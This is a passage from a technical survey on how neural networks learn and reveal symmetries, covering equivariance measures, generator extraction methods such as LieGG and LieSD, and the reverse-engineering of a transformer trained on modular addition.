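Here gₜ is the rotation by t. If f is equivariant, the bracket doesn't depend on t and the derivative is zero. If the output should be invariant, we don't rotate it back, and for points in the plane the derivative is −y · ∂f/∂x + x · ∂f/∂y, as in the rotation test in the first section. For f = x² + 1.1y² this is −2xy + 2.2xy = 0.2xy, so the error at the point (1, 1) is 0.2. To get one number for a whole network, Gruver and colleagues average the squared size of the derivative over a dataset and divide by the number of outputs.

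The derivative also shows where a network breaks the symmetry. For a layer h followed by a layer f,

L(f∘h)(x) = (Lf)(h(x)) + df · (Lh)(x)

The first term is the error that f adds. The second is the error from h after f has magnified or shrunk it, where df is the matrix of f's derivatives.

In image classifiers, much of the error came from aliasing. A grid of pixels can hold detail only down to a certain fineness, and anything finer shows up as a false coarse pattern. When the image shifts, that pattern moves by the wrong amount or in the wrong direction. ReLU and similar functions create fine detail by putting sharp corners into smooth signals, and layers that shrink the image produce coarser grids that can hold less detail. Convolutional networks are designed so that their features follow shifts by whole pixels, but aliasing can still make them fail on a shift by half a pixel.

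Gruver and colleagues measured equivariance in 410 pretrained classifiers from 2022 and earlier. The more accurate classifiers were more equivariant to shifts, and convolutional networks and transformers did not differ significantly at equal accuracy. Larger models, more data and better training reduced the equivariance error more than a filter designed to prevent aliasing did. A transformer fine-tuned on randomly rotated digits misclassified 1.14% of them, compared with 0.68% to 2.28% for several networks with built-in rotation symmetry.

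To use this measure on a hidden layer, we have to specify how its features should rotate, which we usually don't know. *Measuring Learned Equivariance* (Schlesinger, Gatterbauer and Walters, 2026) shows that assuming the wrong rotation can be badly misleading, and proposes a measure that doesn't require us to assume one. We run the layer on a set of inputs and on their transformed copies, compute the similarity of every pair of examples within each set, and compare the two patterns of similarities using centred kernel alignment (CKA). If the transformation only rotates or reflects the feature vectors, the similarities stay the same and CKA is 1.

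The table compares four networks on clouds of points. Lower numbers are supposed to mean more symmetry.

| Network | Lie derivative error | 1 − CKA |
|---|---|---|
| Exact rotation symmetry built in | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| Ordinary, trained on rotated copies | 0.370 | 0.009 |
| Ordinary, trained without them | 0.641 | 0.042 |
| Untrained | 0.252 | 0.460 |

The Lie derivative measure ranks the exactly symmetric network last because its features rotate in a way that the assumed rule doesn't include. It ranks the untrained network first because that network's features barely change with the input, which is the same problem as with the useless neuron of 2009.

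A CKA value of 1 is necessary for this kind of equivariance but doesn't prove it, and a low value can wrongly suggest that equivariance is absent. When Schlesinger and colleagues relabelled the outputs of an exactly equivariant filter without losing any information, CKA fell from 1 to about 0.04. *SEIS* (2026) scores invariance and equivariance separately, but Schlesinger and colleagues found that it misses symmetries that mix a layer's channels.

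### Models of molecules and materials

Symmetry matters more in physics than in photos, because the energy of a molecule can't depend on which way the molecule faces, and the forces on its atoms have to rotate with it. Designers have often built this symmetry into their models, but some recent ones are built without it to save computation and learn it from randomly rotated examples instead.

Neural networks learn most of 3D rotational symmetry quickly. In *Training Dynamics of Learning 3D-Rotational Equivariance*, Shen, Nowara and Maser (2025) measured how much of a model's prediction error comes from imperfect symmetry. On three molecular tasks, the share fell to 2% or less within 1,000 to 10,000 training steps, regardless of model or dataset size. They attribute this to rotation being much easier to learn than the main task. *How simple can you go?* (2025) tested an off-the-shelf transformer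 that predicts forces on atoms. Rotating the input changed its predictions by an average of 0.058 kcal/mol/Å on structures like those in training and 0.060 on held-out ones. Some of that error is systematic bias, so it may not cancel out over a long simulation.

Trained networks look less symmetric under the stricter test in *Reference-free certification of machine-learning interatomic potentials* (2026), which scores models of the forces between atoms for equivariance. Models with built-in rotation symmetry scored above 0.98, and mostly 1.000. Three unconstrained families, PET, ORB and AllScaip, scored close to zero. MatterSim scored 0.90 with one million weights and 0.82 with five million. Some models without built-in mirror symmetry learned it to machine precision, while others with the same construction failed. The amount of training data alone didn't predict which models learned it.

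I see no contradiction between these results, because Shen and colleagues measure the effect on prediction error, while the certification tests measure the symmetry itself.

A proof that assumes exact symmetry does not apply to a model whose symmetry is imperfect, even if the imperfection barely reduces the model's accuracy. In *How unconstrained machine-learning models learn physical symmetries*, Domina, Abbott and colleagues (2026) average over the whole symmetry group to work out which kinds of symmetric behaviour such a model's internal features contain.

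### If the network is symmetric, is each layer?

To rewrite a symmetric network layer by layer with tied weights, we need each layer to respect the symmetry, and not only the final output. Bökman and Kahl (2023), in *Investigating how ReLU-networks encode symmetries*, asked whether the first implies the second. In general it doesn't. Take

f(x, y) = 0 · ReLU(x)

The output is always zero, so swapping x and y doesn't change it. But the only hidden neuron takes x as input, and there is no neuron that takes y to swap it with. Here we can repair the network by setting the dead neuron's incoming weights to zero, but Bökman and Kahl have no general rule for when such a repair exists.

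They do prove that symmetry carries over to the layers in one case, f(x) = W₂ReLU(W₁x) with both matrices square and invertible. Suppose f(Rx) = Sf(x), where R transforms the input and S the output. Write z = W₁x, A = W₁RW₁⁻¹ and B = W₂⁻¹SW₂. The condition becomes

ReLU(Az) = B · ReLU(z) for every z

This is possible only if A and B are the same matrix, and that matrix only reorders the coordinates and multiplies them by positive numbers. Transforming the input therefore has the same effect on the hidden layer as swapping and rescaling neurons, the two standard weight symmetries of ReLU networks. No network of this kind can be exactly equivariant to all rotations of the plane, because the angle of a rotation can increase gradually from zero, but there is no gradual way to reorder coordinates.

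For deeper networks they ran experiments on left-right flips. A convolutional layer applies many small filters to the image, one set for each output channel. It respects the flip if every filter is its own mirror image or has a mirrored twin, with the channels of the previous layer paired up in the same way. Their test has three steps:

1. Flip every filter in the network.
2. Reorder the channels of the flipped network to match the original as closely as possible, by comparing activations on the training data.
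3. Average the weights of the two networks and measure the accuracy.

If every filter has an exact counterpart, the two networks are identical after step 2 and averaging changes nothing. Otherwise, averaging mixes filters that don't match, and accuracy falls. As long as the matching pairs channels off, the averaged weights are exactly tied, so the fall in accuracy is the amount lost by rewriting the network in symmetric form.

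There is reason to expect that making a trained network mirror-symmetric would reduce its performance only slightly. If we mirrored both the starting weights and the training images, training would produce the mirrored network, and that run would be just as likely as the real one. Rahim Entezari and colleagues conjectured in 2022 that separately trained networks usually match after their neurons are reordered. If so, a network should also match its own mirror image after reordering.

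On CIFAR-10, ordinary networks trained with flipped copies lost 4.0% of their accuracy after averaging. The drop was 0.2% when training also penalised any difference between the outputs for an image and its mirror image. Networks with tied weights from the start had half as many weights and were about as accurate as the ordinary ones (89.9% compared with 90.1%).

On ImageNet, merging a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, with its own mirror image reduced accuracy by a relative 3.8% or 5.5%, depending on the training recipe, and by 0.5% with the penalty. Four versions trained without labels lost between 8% and 17%, even though their training also rewarded invariance to flips. Merging two separately trained ResNet-50s loses about 20 percentage points, while the mirror-image merges lost 2.9 and 4.4 points under the two recipes.

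A network trained hard to be flip-invariant is close to one with tied weights, but rewriting it with tied weights doesn't produce an exactly equivalent network. Tied filters also don't always guarantee exact symmetry. Layers that halve the resolution start at the left edge of the image and may not reach the right edge, which is why flipping every filter in one ResNet-50 lowered its accuracy from 76.1% to 74.6%.

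### Averaging over the group

If the layers don't cooperate, we can make the output symmetric from outside. For a finite group G with |G| members, run the network on every transformed copy of the input and average the results:

f̄(x) = (1/|G|) · Σ f(gx), summed over all g in G

The average is exactly invariant, because transforming x only changes the order of the terms. For f̃(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−1.01x), the slightly asymmetric network from the first section, the average of f̃(x) and f̃(−x) is 1.005|x|. If the outputs for the transformed copies of an input differ by at most ε, the average is within ε of the original, so any bound we prove for the average holds for the original with ε added. For outputs that should rotate with the input, such as forces, we rotate each result back before averaging.

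Averaging over a group takes one forward pass per member, so four for quarter turns and eight if we add mirror images. A continuous group would need infinitely many passes, and averaging over a random sample of angles gives only approximate symmetry. A 30-degree turn also damages the image slightly because it has to interpolate between pixels, whereas a quarter turn of a square image only rearranges them.

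Bao and Song (2019), in *Equivariant Neural Networks and Equivarification*, keep the separate results instead of averaging them. If g is a quarter turn, they replace a network F with

F̂(x) = (F(x), F(g⁻¹x), F(g⁻²x), F(g⁻³x))

Turning the input by g moves every entry one place along the list, so F̂ is equivariant. Its first entry is the original output. F̂ needs no new weights, but it takes four evaluations. This method, called "equivarification", also works one layer at a time. In a test on handwritten digits, a network built this way (with some layers enlarged) was trained only on upright digits and got both the digit and its orientation right 96.8% of the time.

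Both constructions work on any network, including one with random weights, so neither is evidence that training found a symmetry. They also don't simplify the network. Because of the symmetry, a verifier would need to check only a quarter of the domain, but the network it checked would contain four copies of the original.

### When the data change

Most of these tests measure symmetry on a sample of inputs, usually similar to the training data. Moskalev, Sepliarskaia and colleagues (2023), in *On genuine invariance learning without weight-tying*, examined symmetry on other inputs. They trained small five-layer networks on handwritten digits in four orientations, leaving out 9 because it looks like an upside-down 6. One network had tied weights, one learned from rotated copies alone, and one learned from rotated copies with an added penalty when its outputs for them differed.

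| Network | Accuracy (%) | Output difference | Similarity of important pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied weights | 94.6 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Rotated copies | 94.0 | 98.6 | 0.17 |
| Rotated copies and penalty | 87.9 | 0.02 | 0.95 |

The network trained on rotated copies was almost as accurate as the one with tied weights, but rotating the digit changed its raw outputs a lot. The last column compares the pixels that mattered most to the decision, after the images are turned back to the same orientation. This network's low figure of 0.17 suggests that it recognises each of the four orientations by a different set of features.

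The researchers then gradually blended the digits into pictures of clothing. The network trained on rotated copies quickly became less invariant, even with slight blending. The other two stayed close to invariant throughout. But the penalty achieves this partly by making the network less sensitive to every change in its input, including the ones that distinguish a 3 from a 5. Moskalev and colleagues prove that minimising the penalty can't increase a linear network's maximum sensitivity, and they measured lower sensitivity in the trained networks too. This lower sensitivity probably explains much of the lost accuracy.

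*Understanding Learning Invariance in Deep Linear Networks* (2025) did not find the same fragility. Its networks learned invariance from transformed digits, and their invariance error did not rise significantly on a completely different dataset. Both papers used small networks, so neither shows what happens in large ones. The best evidence on large networks comes from Gruver and colleagues, whose ImageNet classifiers were less equivariant on test photos than on training photos, and even less equivariant on medical images. Convolutional networks and transformers had gaps of similar size.

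A network can pass a symmetry test on one kind of data and fail it on another, so rewriting the network to enforce the symmetry may change its outputs. Suppose a network looks rotation-invariant on digits, and we rewrite it with tied weights. The new network is also invariant on pictures of clothing, but the original may not be, so the two can disagree on clothing even if they match on every digit we tried.

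## Recovering unknown symmetries from a network's gradients (from 2020)

The tests in the previous section only work if someone specifies the transformation first. A dataset may have symmetries that nobody has thought of, and a network trained on it may have learned them. Researchers have looked for such symmetries in how a network groups its inputs, and later in its gradients, the derivatives of its output with respect to its inputs.

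### Clusters in the last hidden layer

Krippendorf and Syvaeri (2020), in *Detecting Symmetries with Neural Networks*, examined the embedding layer, which is the last layer before the output. One of their examples is a function of the plane,

V = r⁴ − 2.3r²

where r is the distance from the origin. They trained a ReLU network to sort points into 11 classes by their value of V. The class with V ≈ −1 consists of two rings, with radii of about 0.76 and 1.31, while the class with V ≈ 1 is a single ring. The labels don't distinguish the two rings, but the embedding layer did. Several of the two-ring classes clearly split into two clusters, and the one-ring classes didn't split. Points that a rotation can turn into each other ended up together, and points that merely share a label did not.

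The symmetry can be identified from pairs of nearby points p and p′ within a cluster. If a small transformation with generator T connects them, then p′ − p ≈ εTp for some small ε, and linear regression on enough pairs gives T. On artificial point clouds, this method found three generators for rotations in three dimensions and six in four dimensions, the correct numbers. On rotated images of the digit 8, compressed to three numbers each, the main generator was close to an exact rotation.

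The clusters can also reveal discrete symmetries. String theorists use matrices of integers to describe certain geometric spaces called Calabi-Yau manifolds, and many different matrices can describe the same space. Krippendorf and Syvaeri trained a network to predict two numerical properties of each space, then grouped matrices that lay close together in its embedding layer. For 86.6% of the spaces, this identified matrices for the same space with more than 95% accuracy, although the training labels didn't include which matrices belonged together.

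The symmetries didn't show up in the same way when the network was trained to predict numerical values instead of classes. The method's regression also uses the positions of the input points, not the network's response to them, so it measures the network's own symmetry only indirectly.

### AI Feynman's tests

*AI Feynman* (2019) uses a trained network to find a formula for a table of data. The network fills in values between the data points, which makes it possible to test for symmetries such as

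f(x₁ + a, x₂ + a, x₃, …) = f(x₁, x₂, x₃, …)

If this holds, f depends on x₁ and x₂ only through their difference, so one new variable can replace the two. Similar tests look for sums, products and ratios. Because the network only approximates f, the program accepts a mismatch of up to seven times the network's validation error. It then starts again on the simpler problem.

*A framework for learning symbolic turbulence models from indirect observation data* (2025) gives the example of heat flowing through the wall of a pipe:

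2πκL(T₁ − T₂) / ln(r₂/r₁)

Here κ is a constant, L is the length, and T₁, T₂, r₁ and r₂ are the temperatures and radii of the two surfaces. The symmetry tests replace the temperatures with T = T₁ − T₂ and the radii with r = r₂/r₁, which reduces five variables to three. A test for separability then shows that the function is the product of a factor that depends on L and T and a factor that depends on r. Fitting a polynomial gives the first factor, 2πκLT. A brute-force search through short formulas finds ln r, the reciprocal of the second factor.

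These tests miss some simple cases, such as f(x₁ + 2x₂) and f(x₁x₂²), as *Deep Divide-and-Reduce in Symbolic Regression* (2026) points out. The test for a sum adds a to x₁ and subtracts a from x₂, which changes x₁ + 2x₂ by −a. Gradients would reveal the pattern, because ∂f/∂x₂ is twice ∂f/∂x₁ at every point. *AI Feynman 2.0* (Udrescu, Tan and colleagues, 2020) uses gradients of the fitted network to find a much wider range of such patterns.

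The same program can turn a network into a formula. *Machine-learning hidden symmetries* (2021) trains a network to find a change of coordinates that makes a hidden symmetry obvious, then runs AI Feynman on each component of that change. One difficulty is that infinitely many coordinate changes can produce the same simple equation, and training does not favor the simplest one.

### Solving for the generator

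LieGG, the method of Moskalev and colleagues, finds a symmetry by solving linear equations. Suppose that applying exp(th) to the input leaves f unchanged, where h is an unknown n × n matrix. Then f(exp(th)x) doesn't depend on t, and its derivative at t = 0 must be zero. By the chain rule,

Σ (∂f/∂xᵢ) · hᵢⱼ · xⱼ = 0, summed over all i and j

Conversely, if this holds at every point, f stays constant along the whole path that exp(th) traces, so invariance under small transformations implies invariance under large ones. With h = J, the equation is the rotation test from the first section. The Lie derivative method calculates the left side for a given h, whereas LieGG calculates the gradients and solves for h.

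Each data point gives one linear equation in the n² entries of h, with coefficients (∂f/∂xᵢ) · xⱼ. Moskalev and colleagues stack these coefficients into a matrix E, with one row per data point, and call E the network polarization matrix. The generators are the solutions of Eh = 0, where h is written as a column vector, so they form the null space of E.

The function f = x₁² + x₂² has gradient (2x₁, 2x₂). If we list the unknowns in the order h₁₁, h₁₂, h₂₁, h₂₂, the row for a point is (2x₁², 2x₁x₂, 2x₁x₂, 2x₂²).

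| Point | Row of E | Equation |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (2, 0, 0, 0) | h₁₁ = 0 |
| (0, 1) | (0, 0, 0, 2) | h₂₂ = 0 |
| (1, 1) | (2, 2, 2, 2) | h₁₁ + h₁₂ + h₂₁ + h₂₂ = 0 |

The first two equations make h₁₁ and h₂₂ zero, and the third makes h₁₂ and h₂₁ negatives of each other. So h is a multiple of J, the generator of rotations.

However, these three points alone are not evidence of a symmetry, because three equations in four unknowns always have a nonzero solution. For f = x₁² + x₂, the same points allow the generator with rows (1, 0) and (−2, 0). Adding the point (2, 0) rules it out, and no other nonzero generator satisfies all four equations. For x₁² + x₂², J satisfies the equation at every further point.

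With a real network, no h satisfies all the equations exactly, so LieGG uses the singular value decomposition, E = UΣVᵀ. The columns of V are orthogonal candidate generators, and the singular value σ of each measures how badly it violates the equations. In the example, the singular values are about 4.27, 2, 1.32 and 0, and the last belongs to J. The number of singular values close to zero gives the number of independent generators, so users don't have to specify it in advance.

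### Symmetry variance and symmetry bias

Moskalev and colleagues separately measure how far a network is from being invariant to the transformation it has learned and how far that transformation is from the correct one, since either error can occur without the other.

For a small t, applying exp(th) to every input in a dataset of |D| points changes the output by an average squared amount of about t²‖Eh‖²/|D|. For a singular vector, ‖Eh‖ is just σ. They define the symmetry variance as

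σ²/|D|, using the smallest singular value

The symmetry variance measures how far the network is from invariance in the direction where it is most invariant. The symmetry bias is the distance between a generator that LieGG found, scaled to length 1, and the closest generator of the true symmetry. We need to know the true symmetry to calculate the bias but not the variance.

The function x₁² + 1.1x₂² failed the rotation test in the previous section. For this function, LieGG would find the generator with rows (0, −1.1) and (1, 0), which moves points along ellipses and leaves the function exactly unchanged. The symmetry variance is therefore 0, and the symmetry bias relative to true rotation is about 0.05.

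A low variance can be misleading, because a network with a constant output has a variance of 0 for every matrix h. Multiplying a network's outputs by 10 multiplies its variance by 100, so comparing variances requires outputs on the same scale. In their digit experiments, Moskalev and colleagues scaled each output vector to length 1.

### What LieGG found in trained networks

The first experiment used a function of two vectors in five dimensions that depends only on their lengths and the angle between them, so rotating both vectors together leaves it unchanged. An ordinary network trained on examples of this function had ten singular values near zero, matching the ten generators of rotations in five dimensions, and its symmetry bias was close to zero. Small training sets were enough to give accurate generators, and larger ones reduced the variance. As a check, Moskalev and colleagues ran LieGG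 on an untrained network with this symmetry built in, and both measures were zero.

For images, a general h would be far too large. A 28 × 28 image has 784 pixels, so h would have about 615,000 entries. LieGG instead looks for a 2 × 2 matrix that moves the pixels' positions, which has only four unknowns. To get the coefficients, it combines the network's response to each pixel's brightness with the rate at which brightness changes across the image. Moskalev and colleagues blur the images slightly first, because brightness jumps from one pixel to the next.

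They trained two networks on rotated handwritten digits, one with two layers and 40,000 weights and the other with six layers and 160,000. LieGG recovered rotation from both, but the symmetry it found in the smaller network also included some scaling and shearing. The singular values didn't fall to zero as quickly as in the first experiment, so neither network was fully invariant.

A larger comparison covered networks with 40,000 to 200,000 weights and one to five hidden layers. Networks with more weights had lower variance and lower bias. At the same number of weights, deeper networks were more invariant than wide ones if they had enough weights, but the bias fluctuated beyond three layers. More accurate networks tended to have lower variance and bias, but the correlations were only moderate (−0.49 for variance and −0.31 for bias), and some equally accurate networks learned the symmetry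 differently.

Training the first three layers separately before training the rest made the symmetry more precise in the middle layers but left it about the same in the final layer.

LieGG doesn't need the whole training set to extract symmetries. For the five-dimensional function, 0.25% of the training examples gave as precise a result as all of them, and for the digits about 5% were enough.

### Extending the method to equivariance

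LieGG handles only invariance. Hu, Li and Lin (2025), in *Symmetry discovery for different data types*, extend the idea to equivariance with a method called LieSD. If transforming the input by exp(tA) transforms the output by exp(tB), then differentiating at t = 0 gives

∇f(x) · A · x = B · f(x)

where ∇f(x) is the matrix of derivatives of the outputs. This is linear in A and B together, so LieSD solves for both at once, again by singular value decomposition. For invariance, B = 0.

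For example, let f(x) = |x|²x, which multiplies a point's coordinates by its squared distance from the origin. The solutions are combinations of two pairs. One is A = B = J, because rotating the input rotates the output by the same angle. The other is A = I and B = 3I, where I is the identity matrix, because doubling the input multiplies the output by 2³.

Without further restrictions, the null space can contain symmetries that come from quirks of the data. Hu and colleagues trained a network to predict the motion of two bodies of equal mass around their common centre. In this dataset the second body's position is always minus the first's, so transformations that mix the two bodies look like symmetries but have no physical meaning. LieSD excludes them by treating each position and each momentum as a separate channel with its own 2 × 2 generator. It makes a similar adjustment when the output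 is a matrix, such as the moment of inertia of a rigid body. On that task it found five near-zero singular values: three for rotations, one for scaling and one for a transformation that does nothing. When the researchers flattened the matrix into a list of numbers, the count rose to 26, and many of the generators were meaningless.

Hu and colleagues compared LieSD with LieGAN, which comes from *Generative Adversarial Symmetry Discovery* and looks for transformations that preserve the distribution of the data. Both methods worked on the original two-body data, but LieGAN was more accurate. When the researchers made the data uneven, LieGAN failed and LieSD still worked. The next table shows both methods' errors on digits rotated by random angles within a given range. An error of 0 means the generator found matches that of rotation perfectly, and 2 means the two are at right angles.

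| Rotation range | LieSD error | LieGAN error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.633 | 2.00 |
| ±45° | 0.108 | 1.97 |
| ±90° | 0.045 | 1.96 |
| ±135° | 0.031 | 1.99 |
| ±180° | 0.003 | 1.97 |

The results in the LieGAN column may reflect this set-up more than the method. In *LieAugmenter*, Santos-Escriche, Lin and Jegelka (2025) found that LieGAN recovered rotation almost perfectly in a separate experiment with fully rotated digits.

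Some direction always has the smallest singular value, even in a network that has learned no symmetry. The partial match with rotation in the first row for LieSD therefore doesn't show that a network trained on upright digits is invariant to rotation.

### Limits of extraction from gradients

LieGG and LieSD find only continuous symmetries, because discrete ones such as reflections have no generator. They also assume that the transformation is linear, which excludes shifting x₁ and x₂ by the same amount (AI Feynman's first test) unless we add a constant input of 1. For images, LieGG's four unknowns cover rotation, scaling, stretching and shearing, but not changes of colour or lighting.

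The networks were small and fully connected, and Moskalev and colleagues leave larger and more advanced models to future work. Hu and colleagues warn that LieSD relies heavily on accurate gradients, and that the gradients of networks trained on more complex data may be too erratic. When they estimated the gradients from neighbouring data points instead of a network, the error on the moment-of-inertia task rose from 0.00007 to 0.61.

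The symmetry is also not guaranteed to hold between the data points. A near-zero singular value shows that the derivative is small on average over the sample, but proving that the symmetry holds for all inputs would require a bound on the derivative everywhere.

### Nonlinear generators and formulas

To handle nonlinear transformations, we can replace hx with a function v(x) that gives the direction in which each point moves. The condition becomes ∇f(x) · v(x) = 0. If v is a weighted sum of functions from a fixed library, such as 1, x₁, x₂ and x₁², the condition is still linear in the weights, so the same null-space method works. For f = x₂ − x₁³, whose gradient is (−3x₁², 1), the method would find v = (1, 3x₁²), which no 2 × 2 matrix can express. This v moves points along the curves where f is constant.

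The library has to contain the right functions, so *LieDiscover* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) builds it during the search. A model starts from a few simple terms and generates new formulas one at a time, and reinforcement learning rewards it for short formulas that enlarge the set of symmetries. On eight differential equations, the method recovered generators with higher-order polynomial, exponential and trigonometric terms. But another algorithm first identifies the equation from the data, and *LieDiscover* finds the symmetries of that equation, so it doesn't yet show what a trained predictor has learned.

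*Deep Learning Symmetries and Their Lie Groups, Algebras, and Subalgebras* (Forestano, Matchev and colleagues, 2023) trains a neural network to transform a function's inputs without changing the function's output. This only requires evaluating the function, which can have jumps. Further penalties keep the generators distinct and make them closed, meaning that for any two generators A and B, AB − BA is a combination of generators in the set. Users have to try different numbers of generators to find the largest set that works. In all the examples, the function was a known formula rather than a trained network.

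More flexible generators are easier to find but less informative. Every smooth function f(x₁, x₂) has a nonlinear symmetry, because v = (−∂f/∂x₂, ∂f/∂x₁) moves each point along a contour line. Finding such a v for a network is therefore evidence that training discovered a regularity only if v has a simple form. Karjol, Laxmi and Prathosh (2026), in *Learning Operators for Symmetry Discovery*, study symmetry directions that vary from point to point. They note that with a single output, every direction along the contour surface qualifies, so narrowing them down generally takes several outputs.

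### Extraction or joint learning?

In *Learning Equivariant Functions via Quadratic Forms* (2025), Kariol, Kashyap and colleagues object that LieGG analyses a trained network but doesn't construct a symmetric model. Santos-Escriche and colleagues add that if discovery and prediction are separate stages, errors on the task can't be used to improve the estimate of the symmetry. Both groups propose learning the symmetry and the predictor together.

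Kariol and colleagues use the fact that many groups preserve a quadratic form xᵀAx. For example, rotations preserve x₁² + x₂², and the Lorentz transformations of special relativity preserve t² − x² − y² − z² in suitable units. Their model learns the matrix A. For invariant tasks, the predictor receives only xᵀAx or, with several input vectors, the products xᵢᵀAxⱼ, so it can't break the symmetry whatever its weights are. The method is limited to groups that preserve such a form.

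They compared this model with an ordinary network analysed by LieGG on two tasks: learning a synthetic formula (the moment of inertia) and identifying top quarks in particle physics. In the last two columns, 0 means the generators match the true ones.

| Task | Prediction, joint | Prediction, ordinary | Generator error, joint | Generator error, LieGG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic formula | error 0.0018 | error 0.0008 | 0.24 | 1.80 |
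| Moment of inertia | error 0.0019 | error 0.0026 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| Top quarks | 90.4% correct | 83.1% correct | 0.02 | 1.00 |

The joint model recovered the symmetry better on two of the three tasks. But the last column compares LieGG's output with the task's true symmetry, while LieGG is designed to report the network's symmetry. If the network didn't learn the true symmetry, even a correct report would score badly. The same problem affects a test with noisy training labels, in which LieGG's results deteriorated sharply. The ordinary network's prediction error rose to about 11, compared with 0.26 for the joint model, so the ordinary network probably hadn't learned much of a symmetry to extract.

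LieAugmenter, by Santos-Escriche and colleagues, works with any type of predictor. During training, it transforms the inputs with the generators it is learning and penalises predictions that don't change as the symmetry requires. A generator that isn't a symmetry of the task increases the penalty, so training moves away from it. On a molecular energy task, the average error was 37.1 meV (thousandths of an electronvolt), close to the 36.5 meV of a network trained with the true symmetry. Using LieGAN first and then training a predictor gave 43.5 meV.

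The advantage over the two-stage method was less clear on digits. When the training images covered half of all rotation angles and the test images covered the other half, LieAugmenter averaged 90.8% accuracy and the two-stage method with LieGAN averaged 91.6%. Training with the true symmetry gave 99.1%. These experiments compare joint learning with extracting symmetries from the data distribution, not from a trained network, so they aren't direct evidence against LieGG or LieSD.

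Another joint method looks for symmetries in a function's frequencies. In *Spectral Discovery of Continuous Symmetries via Generalized Fourier Transforms*, Karjol, Shubham and Prathosh (2026) describe the input by angles in several planes and express the function as a sum of waves in those angles. If turning every plane by the same angle leaves the function unchanged, the sum can include terms such as cos(θ₁ − θ₂) but not cos(θ₁ + θ₂). The model learns the planes, their relative speeds of rotation and the predictor together. On a double pendulum, the generator it learned had a cosine similarity of 0.9999 with the true one, compared with 0.92 for Augerino, an earlier joint method. The new method can find only one generator at a time, and only for rotations.

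Joint learning is the better choice for someone who wants a new symmetric model but doesn't know the symmetry. However, it can't be used to find out what an existing network has learned, because it trains a new network, and its training objective or architecture pushes that network towards symmetry.

We can also use an extracted symmetry to rewrite the network. If LieGG finds a rotation symmetry, we can average the original network over rotated copies of the input, as in the previous section, and measure how much its outputs change. This doesn't work for every group that LieSD can find. Lorentz transformations, for example, include changes of speed that stretch the coordinates without limit, so there is no uniform average over all of them. The LieGG and LieSD papers extract generators but don't rewrite the networks they analyse.

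## Reading the formula for modular addition out of a network's weights (from 2022)

Methods such as LieGG can identify a symmetry, but they don't show how the network computes with it. Researchers have worked this out from the weights for one small task, modular addition. In modular addition, you add two whole numbers a and b between 0 and p − 1 and take the remainder after dividing by p. Hours on a clock work this way with p = 12, so 8 + 6 gives 2.

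Modular addition, computing *a* + *b* mod *p*, became a standard test case because we know its symmetry exactly but a network has to learn it. Adding 1 to *a* moves the answer up by 1 (or from *p* − 1 back to 0), and adding 1 to *a* while subtracting 1 from *b* leaves the answer unchanged. Each of these two kinds of shift forms a cyclic group with *p* members. The network receives each number as a separate symbol, so nothing in the input shows that 7 comes after 6.

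LieGG can't find discrete symmetries like these shifts. Checking the answers for symmetry also reveals little, because every network that gets all the sums right passes, including one that has memorised the whole table. We have to look inside the network to see whether it uses the symmetry.

The task is also known for grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples, does badly on new ones for a long time, and then learns to get those right too. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) first reported this in *Grokking*. The delay made researchers want to know what was changing inside the network.

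### From weights to waves

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, reverse-engineered a one-layer transformer trained on 30% of all pairs (a, b) for p = 113. The network turns each number into a vector of 128 numbers, called its embedding. Attention then takes weighted averages of the vectors for a and b, with weights that depend on the input, and the result passes through 512 ReLU neurons. The network gives each possible answer c a score, called a logit, and outputs the answer with the highest one.

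The values of one embedding coordinate from a = 0 to a = 112 form a list of 113 numbers. Fourier analysis lets us write any such list as a constant plus waves that complete k full cycles over the list, where the frequency k runs from 1 to 56. Random embeddings would contain all 56 frequencies. In the trained network, only six had large amplitudes, and the later layers used just five of them: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

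Each frequency k arranges the numbers on a circle. If w = 2πk/p, the number a sits at the point (cos wa, sin wa), and adding 1 to a rotates this point by the angle w. The embedding has therefore turned the shift symmetry into a rotation. The rest of the network then does the following for each key frequency:

1. Attention and the ReLU neurons combine the two points into the point for the sum, using
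cos(w(a + b)) = cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb
sin(w(a + b)) = sin wa · cos wb + cos wa · sin wb
2. The output weights compare this point with the point for each candidate c, using
cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) · cos wc + sin(w(a + b)) · sin wc
3. The network adds up the results for all the key frequencies.

The products in the first step come partly from attention. In two of the four attention heads, the attention weights are waves in a and b, and they multiply vectors that contain waves of the same frequency.

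The structured form is then a formula with five fitted coefficients, one for each key frequency:

logit(c) ≈ Σ αₖ · cos(wₖ(a + b − c))

The formula depends only on a + b − c, so it has the cyclic symmetry exactly, even if the network has it only approximately.

### A worked example

Take p = 5, a = 2 and b = 4, with the single frequency k = 1. Each step around the circle is 72 degrees, so a is at 144 degrees and b at 288. The first identity gives

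cos(w(a + b)) = (−0.809)(0.309) − (0.588)(−0.951) = 0.309

and the second gives sin(w(a + b)) = 0.951. This is the point at 72 degrees, where the number 1 sits. The score for each c is cos(72° · (6 − c)):

| c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 0.309 | 1 | 0.309 | −0.809 | −0.809 |
| k = 2 | −0.809 | 1 | −0.809 | 0.309 | 0.309 |
| Sum | −0.5 | 2 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

With k = 1 alone, the correct answer, c = 1, scores 0.691 higher than the next-best answer. Adding the second frequency increases the gap to 2.5, because the two waves peak together only at the correct answer.

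For p = 113, a wrong answer can score almost as high as the right one at a single frequency. At k = 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, while the right answer scores 1. At k = 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.990, so its scores at the two frequencies add up to almost zero.

### Testing the formula by deleting parts of the network

The fitted formula explains 95% of the variance in the logits. To test whether the network's performance depends on these waves, which the fit alone doesn't show, Nanda and colleagues removed or replaced parts of the network and measured its loss on pairs outside the training set. Lower loss is better, and random guessing would give about 4.7.

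| Change | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 24 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Replace the logits with the formula | 4.7 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Keep only the key frequencies in the logits | 7.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Keep only ten directions in the ReLU layer's output, two per key frequency | 11.9 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Remove those ten directions | 5.27 |

Removing any one of the key frequencies from the logits also made the loss much worse, while removing any other frequency did no harm.

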